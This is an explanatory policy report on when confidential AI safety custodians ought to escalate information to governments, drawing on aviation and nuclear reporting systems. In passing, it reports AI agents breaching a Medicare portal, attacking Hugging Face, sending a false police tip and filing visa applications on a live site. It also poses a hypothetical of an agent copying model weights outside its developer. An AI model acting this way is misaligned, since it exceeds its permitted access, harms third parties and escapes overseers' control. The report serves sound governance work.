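# When confidential AI safety bodies must tell governments about risks

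## What a confidential custodian is, and what an escalation rule contains

A confidential custodian is a body that holds other organisations' safety information under a promise of confidentiality. The information may come from an AI developer, an employee, a pilot or the operator of a power plant. Dangerous industries have relied on custodians for decades. Since 1975, people who work in American aviation have been able to report errors and close calls to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) attribute part of the trust in that system to NASA not regulating airlines. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) now confide in outside bodies too. Most of these bodies are non-state, meaning they are not part of any government.

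A custodian will eventually learn something that a government would want to know. An escalation rule sets out in advance when the custodian must or may pass confidential information to a public authority, and when it must keep silent. If the custodian withholds evidence of a serious danger, the only bodies with legal power to intervene will not know about it. But if it discloses information too readily, it may soon have nothing to pass on, because its sources report less or report less candidly (the chilling effect).

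In 2026, OpenAI discovered that one of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the company waited a month to tell the Australian government and then wrote to a general public inbox. If an outside evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement had seen the breach in the first week, it would have needed an escalation rule to determine whether it should tell the government itself.

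### Why sources confide in a custodian

Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a candid report may record what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time, all of which would help a plaintiff, a regulator or a prosecutor. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, list developers' worries about reporting: competitors might get hold of commercially sensitive details, news of an incident might hurt the firm's reputation, and disclosure might expose it to lawsuits, while rivals who report nothing avoid these risks. They add that if the law obliges developers to disclose the results of safety tests, some may test less rigorously. Those developers could then avoid finding problems that they would have to report.

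Companies fear publicity as well as punishment, because even an agency that doesn't want to penalise anyone may have to release the information it holds. In testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in June 2026, Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, asked for clear guidance on when information that companies volunteer to agencies may become public (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The worry already seems to affect behaviour. TechTarget's *Security worries and warnings as AI use expands* reported that some companies hesitated to share sensitive information when the White House cyber director's office asked about AI and security.

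A custodian answers these fears by having no power to fine anyone and by limiting who reads what it receives. Wei and Heim argue that reporters may trust a body more when it cannot punish them, and they cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to submit incident reports if the law protected those reports from discovery in litigation. (That is what doctors predicted about themselves; the survey did not observe them reporting.)

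Some of the testimony about AI comes from interested parties, since the Forum's members are the firms that a regulator would penalise. Doctors have similar fears, though, so it is unlikely that the firms simply invented theirs. A better reason for doubt is that confidentiality may not be enough. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for American railways, modelled on the aviation one. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of 800 railroad companies took part, and that some of those later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Confidentiality removes one reason for keeping quiet, but the source still needs a reason to speak, usually the expectation of learning something useful in return.

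### Who holds AI safety information in 2026

The Frontier Model Forum runs a confidential exchange among six large developers. METR, a non-profit evaluator, investigated the attack that OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, after OpenAI allowed an outside inquiry. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, also reported on the attack. Such evaluators may see a great deal, especially in embedded assessments, which give outsiders employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Incident-reporting centres for AI remain largely proposals. Wei and Heim record calls for official or centralised systems, and commentators most often recommend American aviation's system as a model.

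External auditors of AI companies will soon become another group of custodians. Six companies signed a White House accord on AI controls in September 2026 and, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. These auditors will presumably see information that reflects badly on the companies. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, a committee of each company's board will oversee the auditors' reports, but the accord has no legal force and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance.

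Governments also hold such information. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI systems discover. The US Treasury, the Department of War and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA manage it. A company that confides in Gold Eagle has already told the government, so the open questions are which other officials may see the information and what they may do with it.

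There appears to be no dedicated custodian of AI safety information with a statutory duty to escalate. The American and European reporting duties that Fischer and Presta survey fall on developers. Any duty on an evaluator or an industry body to escalate therefore depends mostly on private contracts, few of which outsiders can read.

### The Frontier Model Forum's exchange

The Frontier Model Forum is the clearest working example of a non-state custodian in AI. In March 2025, all its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information. The first is vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) or poisoned training data. The second is threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them. The third is "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that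 could cause large-scale harm, for example in weapons development, offensive hacking or autonomous action. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, sharing was limited to member firms for the time being.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, its members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols by February 2026. Three members have also used the channel against a commercial threat, pooling information to detect rivals who train imitation models on the outputs of American ones, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Channels to governments were still only an aim in February 2026.

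The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with what it learns. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, running evaluations, preparing incident-response plans and fixing weaknesses in the recipient's own systems, but not warning a public authority. A member may still brief the government about its own models, and many developers have bilateral channels for doing so, as Meserole told Congress. The difficult case is a member that learns of a danger from a competitor's submission. A forum comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, noted that the full agreement was not public, so an outsider cannot tell whether it forbids that member to warn anybody, makes an exception for emergencies, or does not address the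 case.

The Forum argues that firms will rationally limit what they share if taking part in an exchange exposes them to reporting requirements. This is persuasive for routine submissions about jailbreaks, but weaker for the rare submission that reveals an emergency, because acting on it might be worth losing some later submissions.

### Duty, permission and bar

Escalation rules differ most in how binding they are. In a hypothetical case, an evaluator working inside a developer finds records showing that an agent has copied the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to a server outside the company. The developer has told nobody.

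A duty requires the evaluator to disclose. For example, its contract might require it to notify the national cybersecurity agency whenever it confirms that weights have left the developer's control. A permission allows the evaluator to disclose but doesn't require it to. The contract might let it notify the agency if it believes the developer is failing to contain the problem. A bar forbids disclosure, and the contract might let the evaluator raise the matter only with the developer's own staff.

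Under a duty to report, the source knows the terms before it opens its files, and pleading with the custodian is useless. But somebody has to draft the duty before the emergency, and may fail to foresee the one that comes. A permission to report leaves room for judgement, but an evaluator depends on developers for access and often for its next engagement, so it has a standing reason not to report when doing so would anger them. The source also cannot predict when the evaluator will report. A bar on reporting reassures the source most but protects the public least in an emergency. A contract that promises confidentiality without mentioning emergencies will probably work as a bar, since few custodians would risk a lawsuit on their own reading of an unwritten exception.

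### The parts of a rule

A usable rule must specify eight things besides its force. The table gives an illustrative answer to each for the case of the copied weights, and a reasonable drafter could change every one of them.

| Part | What it settles | One possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | Who judges whether the rule applies | Two named directors of the evaluator |
| Trigger | The fact or judgement that brings the rule into play | Model weights outside the developer's control |
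| Evidence | How sure the decision-maker must be | Log records that two staff members have checked separately |
| Recipient | Which authority hears of it | The duty officer of the national cybersecurity agency |
| Deadline | How fast, and counted from when | 24 hours after confirmation |
| De-identification | Which identifying details the custodian removes | Names of staff, but not of the developer |
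| Warning | Whether the source hears first | Notice to the developer at the same moment |
| Use restriction | What the authority may do with the information | Containment only, with no penalties based on the notice |

Wei and Heim's framework for incident-reporting systems has seven dimensions. Several also apply to escalation rules, including who receives reports, how far a risk has materialised, and what the recipient does afterwards. Its choice between voluntary and mandatory reporting corresponds roughly to permission and duty. The framework has no place for a bar or for a warning to the source, because in ordinary reporting the source decides whether to send the information, whereas in escalation a custodian decides whether to pass on information that belongs to someone else.

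The trigger is the hardest part of an escalation rule to draft. It can be a category exclusion, which exempts a type of event, such as an accident or a crime, from the promise of confidentiality from the start. It can also depend on imminence, meaning that the harm, or the last chance to prevent it, must be close in time. Loose wording makes evasion easier. Wei and Heim cite Kesari's 2023 study of American data-breach laws. Some of these laws exempted encrypted data, and companies then failed to report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Narrow wording can exclude informative incidents. Few incidents that year taught outsiders more than the Hugging Face attack, but Californian officials said it did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes.

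The effect of a reporting deadline depends on which event it is counted from. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. The company detected it in late September and notified the department in early October. Hoefer reports that the police complained of a delay of roughly two months. A deadline counted from detection would have done little to shorten that delay. The Frontier Model Forum objects that very short deadlines produce unreliable reports if the rule expects a full analysis. For serious incidents, Wei and Heim suggest avoiding this with a brief notice soon after discovery, which the sender may amend as the investigation proceeds.

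The choice of recipient deserves more thought than it usually gets, as the email to the Australian inbox suggests. Kolt and colleagues would look for a recipient with secure information handling, technical competence, legal authority to respond, and independence. They also doubt that removing names always hides a developer's identity, because a reader may infer it from the evaluations a report describes. With so few companies at the frontier, that will happen often. Kolt and colleagues would in any case give the identities to government bodies that can keep them confidential, and share de-identified versions with other developers and outside experts.

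Warning the developer that supplied the information gives it a chance to correct a mistake before an agency acts, but also gives a dishonest developer time to hide evidence. A drafter might therefore make the warning the default and let the custodian skip it if the custodian suspects concealment.

### What escalation is not

A developer that reports its own incident breaks no confidence, because the secret is its own. When Anthropic found that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, it told the government itself. Such reports matter a great deal to custodians, because a developer that reports promptly leaves them little to escalate.

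Whistleblowing starts with an individual, typically an employee who goes outside the organisation because its own channels have failed or seem likely to. The employer has not agreed to this and usually learns of it afterwards. Properly designed escalation follows terms that the source accepted before it shared anything.

The AI Incident Database is not a confidential custodian, because it publishes the reports it collects from the public. Publication reaches everyone, including attackers and competitors. Under an escalation rule, a custodian can instead send a dangerous detail to one agency that can act on it. This matters most for security flaws, since a public description may help attackers.

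Courts can also compel a custodian to disclose information. A litigant or prosecutor starts this process, usually after the harm has occurred, and it does not depend on the custodian's view of the danger. A contractual bar on disclosure limits what the custodian may volunteer, but it will not normally defeat a valid subpoena. Sources know this, and Wei and Heim note that firms that fear litigation may deliberately keep fewer records. A custodian can therefore keep its promise of confidentiality and still receive little information, for reasons unrelated to its escalation rule.

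## Aviation: accidents and crimes are excluded from confidentiality

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) addresses part of the trigger problem by excluding accidents and crimes from its promise of confidentiality. Pilots who report either get no protection, and they see a printed warning about this on the form before they write anything. Almost everything else stays confidential, including unintentional breaches of the flying rules. ASRS also passes urgent hazards to the authorities, but without names.

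### The crash that led to the system

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles airport in Virginia, descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died, according to *Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a presentation by the system's director (Hooey, 2021). Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no channel for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

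The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in the spring of 1975. It decided the programme would work much better if NASA, rather than the regulator, received and analysed the reports. The two agencies signed an agreement that August, and NASA began operating the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976.

NASA, a federal agency, runs ASRS with some funding from the FAA, so the reports have a state custodian. But NASA cannot fine a pilot or suspend a licence, and it bars ASRS analysts, researchers and managers from ongoing employment with the FAA or an airline. For a pilot deciding whether to report, that separation probably matters more than whether the custodian is public or private.

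### How NASA screens a report

The FAA's advisory circular AC 00-46F, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), sets out the current procedure. The FAA lists it as active, and NASA cited it in April 2026 as one of the two documents behind the system's protections. The circular is guidance and has no legal force of its own.

NASA's analysts first check each report for three kinds of information.

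| What the report contains | Who receives it | Names attached? |
|---|---|---|
| Information about a criminal offence | The Department of Justice and the FAA | Yes |
| Information about an accident | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, and the FAA | Yes |
| Time-critical safety information | The FAA and other interested parties | No, NASA removes them first |

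The circular requires prompt referral in all three cases. NASA gives hijacking, bomb threats and drug running as examples of excluded crimes. The circular does not define an accident, but the federal regulations in the eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* define it as an event between boarding and disembarking in which somebody dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged. An injury that requires more than 48 hours in hospital counts as serious. Dented skin or a damaged wingtip does not count as substantial damage. Analysts who use this definition can usually tell an accident from a near miss without much judgement.

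The reporter's name and contact details are on a detachable identification strip. For an ordinary report, NASA stamps the strip, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy, though an analyst may phone the reporter first to clarify something. NASA also destroys the original report after processing, so it has no name to disclose if a court later asks for one. NASA may keep the strip only when the report describes an accident or a crime.

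The hazard route depends more on judgement. Two analysts screen every report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* (last updated March 2024); Hooey gave the figure as three days in 2021. If they find a hazard, NASA can alert an organisation able to correct it, but has no authority to require a fix. It sends Alert Bulletins for time-critical matters and "For Your Information" notices for less urgent ones. It discusses some of both more fully in a monthly teleconference with the FAA and others.

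Alerts are rare. NASA issued 36 in February 2026, about one for every 250 reports it received that month. In the decade to 2023, about a quarter of alerts concerned the condition and maintenance of airport facilities, the most common subject. One notice from 2023 concerned taxiway markings, signs and charts at Los Angeles International Airport. An airport representative replied that the area met the standards, but agreed that crews might struggle to make out the markings in bad weather. The airport said it would repaint an "X" marking to make it larger and closer to the runway edge. NASA chose this case as an example of success, and its briefing gives no figure for how often recipients do nothing. Still, the case shows that an alert can get a hazard corrected even when nobody has broken a rule.

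### What the FAA may do with a report

A federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, bars the FAA's Administrator from using reports submitted to NASA under the programme, "or information derived therefrom", in any enforcement action, except for information about "accidents or criminal offenses which are wholly excluded from the Program". The FAA adds in its circular that it will not ask NASA for reports or for anything else that might identify the people involved.

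This restriction covers only the report, so the FAA can still act if it learns of the same violation from radar records or another pilot. The regulation binds only the FAA and does not mention prosecutors or private litigants. The main protection against them is that NASA no longer has the reporter's name.

Pilots get a second benefit, a waiver of penalties, for cases where the FAA does learn of the violation elsewhere. The agency may still record a finding of violation, but it will not impose a civil penalty or suspend the pilot's certificate if the pilot meets four conditions:

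- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the pilot lacks qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he or she knew or should have known about it.

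The pilot keeps the stamped strip as proof of filing and produces it if necessary, so NASA never has to confirm who reported. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, advice from the legal plan of an American pilots' association, notes that the waiver is available even when the FAA knew of the problem before the pilot filed. A pilot therefore has good reason to file promptly even after a controller has told them to call about a possible deviation.

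ASRS thus offers reporters a waiver of penalties as well as confidentiality. A non-government body that holds AI information could copy the identification strip and the screening of reports, but it could not waive penalties, because only the authority that imposes a penalty can promise to forgo it.

### Three invented reports

Suppose an airline's first officer reports that her crew misheard an altitude and climbed to within 300 feet of another aircraft. Nobody was hurt and neither aircraft was damaged, so this was not an accident, and an honest mistake like this is not normally a crime. NASA removes the identifying details from her report and returns the strip to her. If the FAA learns of the error from radar records, she avoids a penalty as long as she meets the four conditions. The airline must immediately notify the NTSB if the aircraft was flying under instrument rules and the crew had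 to obey an automatic collision warning to avert a substantial risk of collision, but her own report stays confidential.

A private pilot might report that he flew home an hour after drinking most of a bottle of whisky. Federal rules forbid anyone to act as a crew member within eight hours of drinking, under the influence of alcohol, or with an alcohol concentration of 0.04 or more. Breaking an aviation regulation is not automatically a crime, but the same rules refer to state and local laws on similar conduct. If one of those laws makes his flight a crime, the exclusion applies. NASA would then send the report, with his name on it, to the Justice Department and the FAA, and section 91.25 would not stop the FAA from using it against him.

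A pilot who drinks one glass of wine seven hours before take-off breaks the eight-hour rule, perhaps without committing any crime. NASA would probably keep a report of this confidential, though the pilot could not claim the waiver if he knew what he was doing. So deciding whether a report describes a crime requires some legal judgement in borderline cases.

The third report arrives late on a Friday. An airline captain writes that fresh paint at a regional airport makes a taxiway look like the runway at night, and that she noticed only seconds before starting her take-off. She is reporting neither an accident nor a crime, but the hazard could kill people the next day. The analysts should classify the report as time-critical, remove her identifying details, and alert the FAA and the airport. But they have five working days, until the following Friday, for the first screening, and the circular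 sets no deadline in hours for the alert.

In practice the captain would tell the control tower or the airport that night. ASRS seems to rely on people having quicker ways to report an emergency than a form. If she had taken off from the taxiway, her airline would have had to notify the NTSB at once. An AI evaluator, by contrast, might be the only outsider who knows of a danger and have no equivalent of the tower to call.

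### Programmes that draw the line elsewhere

American airlines also run the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), which the FAA describes in its circular *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020). The FAA's *N 8900.765* (2026), a notice to its staff, shows that the agency still treats that circular series as its ASAP guidance. Employees report to a committee made up of a manager, an inspector from the FAA, which is the regulator, and, where there is one, an employee representative. The members decide together whether to accept each report and what corrective action to recommend. If they cannot agree about a report that involves an apparent violation, the inspector decides.

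The FAA takes no enforcement action over reports that the committee accepts. This protection does not cover criminal activity, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol or intentional falsification, which the FAA calls "the Big Five". Accidents are not on the list. Alcohol is, so the whisky drinker's case can be settled without researching state law.

A mistaken exclusion can also be undone. According to the FAA's *Guidelines for Excluding ASAP Reports*, if an investigation finds that the event did not involve any of the five grounds for exclusion, the agency sends the report back to the committee, which may then accept it. The ASRS circular has no comparable procedure for a report that NASA wrongly classified as criminal. An AI contract could usefully include one, although a government that had already read the report could only agree not to use what it learned.

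ASAP has this flexibility because the regulator sees the reports from the start, which leaves little to escalate. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (2026) runs an ASAP for participating operators, and FAA guidance allows outside facilitators, but even in privately run programs each committee includes an FAA inspector. The AI developers in the Frontier Model Forum's exchange have not accepted a regulator in a similar role.

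Britain's equivalent of ASRS, the Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme (CHIRP), is a charity with its own trustees, not a government body. It began in 1982 and was modelled on ASRS, according to Patient Safety Learning's *CHIRP Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme*. The Charity Commission's *The CHIRP Charitable Trust* lists its income as about £587,000 in the year to March 2024. The UK regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, funds the aviation programme, but CHIRP says donors have no part in its strategic or operational decisions.

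CHIRP promises reporters more confidentiality than NASA does. It passes information to outside bodies only if the reporter agrees, and only in de-identified form, as the British Gliding Association's *Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting* (2025) explains. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme (CHIRP)* (2024) tells people to use official channels for accidents and other occurrences that they must report by law, which keeps most accidents out of CHIRP. But the authority's circular names no exception for a crime confessed to CHIRP or for an urgent hazard whose reporter refuses consent. On those terms, CHIRP could not disclose either one unless the reporter agreed.

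CHIRP's consent rule is less risky than it sounds, because a pilot who reports a confusing runway wants it repainted and should usually agree to share the report. CHIRP also doesn't present itself as an emergency service; its team works part-time and checks the inbox for follow-up queries once a week. The same rule would work much worse for an AI evaluator, whose source would be the developer. It would let the developer block disclosure to the government, even in the cases that matter most, where the developer may be the one party that wants the government not to know.

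In the European Union, protection depends on the degree of fault. Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, engineers and others to report listed occurrences within 72 hours, and also provides for voluntary reports. Subject to national criminal law, member states must not bring proceedings over unpremeditated or inadvertent infringements that they know of only through these reports. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct, or a manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility. These tests follow culpability more closely than the American categories do, but they give pilots less certainty, because a pilot filling in a report cannot be sure how an official will later describe the same conduct.

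### Whether category exclusions would suit AI

The best argument for excluding whole categories of events from confidentiality is that sources know the exclusions before they report. A pilot who ignores the warning on the form and describes a bomb threat cannot fairly accuse NASA of breaking a promise when it forwards the report. An evaluator's contract could list excluded events in the same way.

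Excluding whole categories of events from confidentiality also protects the body that holds the reports from pressure. An analyst who finds a hijacking in a report does not have to decide whether it is serious enough to pass on. This would help an AI evaluator even more than it helps NASA, because an evaluator may depend on the companies it evaluates for its next contract, while NASA does not depend on pilots in this way.

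The record of ASRS is encouraging but does not prove much about the exclusions themselves. The FAA states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management, and thousands of reports still arrive each month. But the FAA has an interest in making that claim, and the waiver gives pilots a selfish reason to file whatever they think of the exclusions. Pilots also lose little secrecy when NASA forwards an accident report, because a crash leaves wreckage and the operator must notify the NTSB anyway. An AI accident might leave traces only in the developer's own logs, so excluding it from confidentiality would give the government much more new information, and the developer would lose correspondingly more secrecy.

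The exclusion for crimes is too broad to copy unchanged. It covers crimes such as drug smuggling even when the pilot flies safely. An evaluator with access to a developer's internal documents might find signs of tax fraud or copyright infringement, neither of which bears on whether a model is dangerous. If the evaluator had to report all such signs to the government, developers would show it less. A better rule would cover only offences relevant to the danger, much as ASAP singles out alcohol. Even then, the evaluator might not know whether a crime had taken place. When an agent breaks into another company's computers during a test, whether that is a crime may depend on what the staff knew or intended, which is hard to determine quickly.

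AI has no settled equivalent of the aviation accident. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) cites the OECD's definition of an AI incident as an event involving an AI system in which harm occurred. The harms include injury and property damage, but also human rights violations and disruption of critical infrastructure. The paper adds that other definitions differ in how close an event must come to causing harm, and that even near misses can be valuable to learn from. If an exclusion used the widest of these definitions, confidentiality would cover little of what evaluators are meant to find. The facts of an incident can also be hard to establish. The paper describes incidents with AI agents as sequences of reasoning steps, memory accesses and tool uses, which may involve several models at once.

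A drafter can avoid much of the difficulty of defining an accident by listing observable events instead. Aviation regulations already do this for serious incidents that are not accidents. The operator must notify the NTSB of an in-flight fire, a landing on a taxiway, or damage to property other than the aircraft that would cost more than $25,000 to repair. A comparable entry for AI might be an agent gaining access to a computer system outside the test environment without the owner's permission. That wording would have covered both the Medicare portal incident and the attack on Hugging Face, whatever a court later decided about fault. A list would still miss dangers that nobody thought to include.

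Such a gap is serious because the worst hazards may be neither crimes nor accidents. The United crew's near miss in 1974 was neither. If ASRS had existed then with only its two exclusions, NASA would have had no grounds to warn anyone, and TWA's pilots might have flown the same approach unaware of the danger. Only the hazard route could have carried the warning, and it depends on an analyst recognizing that a report matters. An AI evaluator would be in the same position if it found, before release, that a model can help design a biological weapon, since there would be nothing yet to classify as an accident or a crime.

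The hazard route will not transfer to AI unchanged either. NASA can tell an airport about a misleading marking without naming the pilot, because the problem is the marking. When the hazard is a model or a developer's failure to contain it, a warning that omits the developer's name may be useless to the agency receiving it. Leaving out employees' names would still protect them, but the warning would expose the company that supplied the information.

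## Nuclear power: the regulator may read the industry body's findings

In the United States, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities fund and govern, evaluates every commercial nuclear plant and keeps its reports confidential. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects the plants, may read these reports with the plants' names included. Its staff read them at the plant or at INPO's offices in Atlanta and leave them there.

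### How INPO evaluates a plant

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that it wasn't enough for utilities to meet the regulations, and recommended that the industry set and police higher standards of its own, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by GAO, the audit office of Congress. The utilities founded the institute, known as INPO, in 1979.

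INPO describes its present work in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. INPO is a non-profit corporation with about 375 staff and an operating budget of about $110 million, most of it from members' dues. Its 22 members are all the organisations licensed to operate or build commercial nuclear plants in the United States. It is therefore a non-state custodian whose sources sit on its board.

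In a full evaluation, 18 to 25 specialists watch daily work at a plant, observe operating crews in simulated emergencies, and examine maintenance, training and safety culture. A smaller team visits about midway between full evaluations, so each plant is visited roughly every two years. INPO gives the plant an overall score from 1 to 5 and presents its findings to the utility's chief executive. Most of the utilities share an insurer, which receives the reports, and a bad result can raise a utility's premiums.

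Utilities put up with this partly because a serious accident at one plant would hurt all of them. They also trust INPO to keep what it learns within the industry. Members may not distribute its reports outside their own organisations, and INPO argues that plant staff speak frankly only if they expect what they say to be used privately and constructively.

### The memorandum, clause by clause

INPO and the NRC have had written terms for sharing information since the early 1980s. In *Memorandum of Agreement with INPO and NSAC on a Cooperative Relationship*, Dircks (1981) told the NRC's commissioners that all parties had signed an agreement on operating data. The agreement published in December 2010 is almost identical to the NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007). In *Updated Memorandum of Agreement*, Andersen (2010) explained to the agency's chief of operations that the revision only recorded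 a new name for one of INPO's products.

The memorandum gives the NRC four main ways to learn what INPO knows.

| Information | How the NRC gets it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Events that INPO has screened as significant | INPO tells NRC staff in periodic conference calls and later supplies its finished reports | The NRC treats the reports as proprietary and does not publish them |
| Performance data for named plants | INPO supplies selected data, mostly on request | The NRC checks the figures with the plant before using them in a decision about it |
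| Plant evaluation reports | Inspectors read them at the plant, and NRC managers can read them in Atlanta | The Atlanta reading is for generic review |
| Evaluations in progress | An NRC observer may accompany the team | The utility must agree |

The first row comes closest to an escalation duty. INPO "will notify" the NRC when INPO itself judges an event or safety issue to be significant, without asking the plant for permission. The calls may cover only facts, not advice on policy or regulation, so that INPO does not become an unofficial adviser to the agency that oversees its members.

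None of this is enforceable. The memorandum expressly states that it is not a contract, even where it uses words such as "shall" or "will". The NRC may depart from it whenever its regulatory responsibilities require, though it will warn INPO first where appropriate and practical. This suits a regulator, which should not give up its power to act in an emergency. But INPO could also stop cooperating without breaching a contract, and a utility that confides in INPO relies on the NRC's goodwill as much as on the memorandum's text.

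Another clause covers information that one party holds in confidence. The memorandum excludes fragmentary information about work in progress and anything received on a privileged basis. But once a party has verified such information and found it important to significant safety conclusions, that party must take "appropriate and timely steps" to remove the information from restricted status. If INPO heard an unconfirmed rumour that a plant had falsified its pump tests, it could keep the rumour to itself. If its team then confirmed the falsification and based a major safety finding on it, the information could no longer stay restricted.

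AI contracts could usefully borrow this idea, because it lets an evaluator investigate a suspicion before the government becomes involved. As drafted, though, the clause lets the party that holds the information decide when it counts as verified, sets no time limit for "timely", and lifts a restriction without ensuring that anyone is told. An evaluator that wanted to avoid a quarrel with a developer could leave its finding unverified indefinitely.

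The memorandum also limits what the NRC does with the findings it reads. Because INPO has its own ways of getting members to correct faults, the NRC pursues correction of a finding only when it involves a significant safety problem that the NRC has no other reasonable way to address. If a utility identifies a breach of the rules as a result of an INPO evaluation, the NRC treats it like any other breach the utility finds itself, which usually means more leniently than one found by inspectors. Utilities therefore have some reason to use INPO's visits to find and correct breaches.

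The 1988 memorandum, attached to a constituents' complaint that Senator Alfonse D'Amato (1990) forwarded to the NRC, asked for slightly more than the 2007 version. It required both best efforts and reasonable care to ensure that significant safety information reached the other party in time, while the 2007 version required only best efforts. The 1988 text also said that the NRC's role would "primarily" involve "potentially" significant problems it could not otherwise address, and by 2007 both words had been removed. These changes may have been meant only to tidy a document that bound nobody, but both reduced what the public could expect from it.

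The latest version that appears to be public, the NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2013), took effect on 11 September 2013 and has the same general purpose of exchanging experience, information and data. INPO's chapter, written in January 2025, lists four provisions of the arrangement: exchange of selected generic documents, access to common data, NRC observers on some INPO visits, and NRC observers at meetings of the board that accredits training programmes. The list does not mention the NRC reading evaluation reports, but it may be incomplete.

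### Access in place of transfer

According to GAO, the NRC's 1990 instructions required its resident inspectors, the staff stationed at each plant, to read INPO's evaluation reports and record that they had done so. The inspectors checked whether INPO's results broadly agreed with the NRC's own, and whether the utility had reported every significant safety issue that INPO had identified. They were told not to take possession of the reports, copy them for colleagues or base regulatory action on them.

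If a report raised a question that could substantially affect safety in the short term, the inspector or a regional supervisor, with the regional administrator's agreement, was to ask the utility what it had done about the problem. The utility's answer then became part of the NRC's ordinary oversight, and the agency could act on it, and on what its inspectors saw themselves, without citing INPO.

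This procedure protects INPO's reports from publication. A federal court held in 1990 that the NRC could keep INPO's event reports secret, but NRC staff told GAO that they would release any INPO report in their possession if the law required it. An evaluation report is much harder to obtain from the NRC if it never enters the agency's files. NASA applies the same principle when it returns the identification strip to pilots.

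INPO also wanted its evaluations kept separate from enforcement. The constituents' complaint that D'Amato forwarded quotes an INPO memorandum warning that "public and/or political pressure" might push the NRC to follow up evaluations with regulatory action.

Reading reports without keeping copies has drawbacks for the regulator. An inspector will find it harder to compare this year's report with one from five years ago, or to prove later what a report contained. Inspectors who each read about only one plant are more likely to miss a pattern across several, although managers can look for such patterns in Atlanta. And if an inspector misunderstands a technical finding, no colleague at headquarters has the document needed to correct the mistake.

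A similar arrangement could work for an embedded assessment of an AI developer. A government official could read the evaluators' full report at the developer's office, including the company's name and the technical details, and then question the company. The developer would keep its trade secrets out of government files, and the evaluator would not have to decide alone what the government should hear. But the government would need officials who understood the report and visited often enough to read it in time. The NRC already has such officials at each plant, but no government appears to have them inside AI developers.

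### The operators' own duties to report

INPO can keep its reports confidential at a tolerable risk because the plants themselves must report most serious problems to the NRC, mainly under three sets of federal rules.

- Under 10 CFR 50.72, a plant that declares an emergency must notify the NRC within an hour. Less urgent events have deadlines of four or eight hours.
- Under 10 CFR 50.73, the operator must send a written account of listed events, generally within 60 days of discovering them. The events include shutdowns that the plant's operating limits require and conditions that those limits prohibit.
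- Under 10 CFR Part 21, operators and their suppliers must report defects in safety-related components that could create a substantial safety hazard. Once a responsible officer learns of such a defect, the company has two days to notify the NRC.

Suppose an INPO team discovers that both of a plant's emergency diesel generators share a wiring fault that would have stopped them from starting in a blackout. INPO's report on the finding is confidential, but the operator must still telephone the NRC within eight hours of learning of the fault, because it could have disabled a safety function. The operator then files a written account, which the public can read. If the fault is in a component that a supplier sold to several plants, Part 21 may also apply. The resident inspector can look at the generators that afternoon, and later reads INPO's report and can check the operator's account against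 it.

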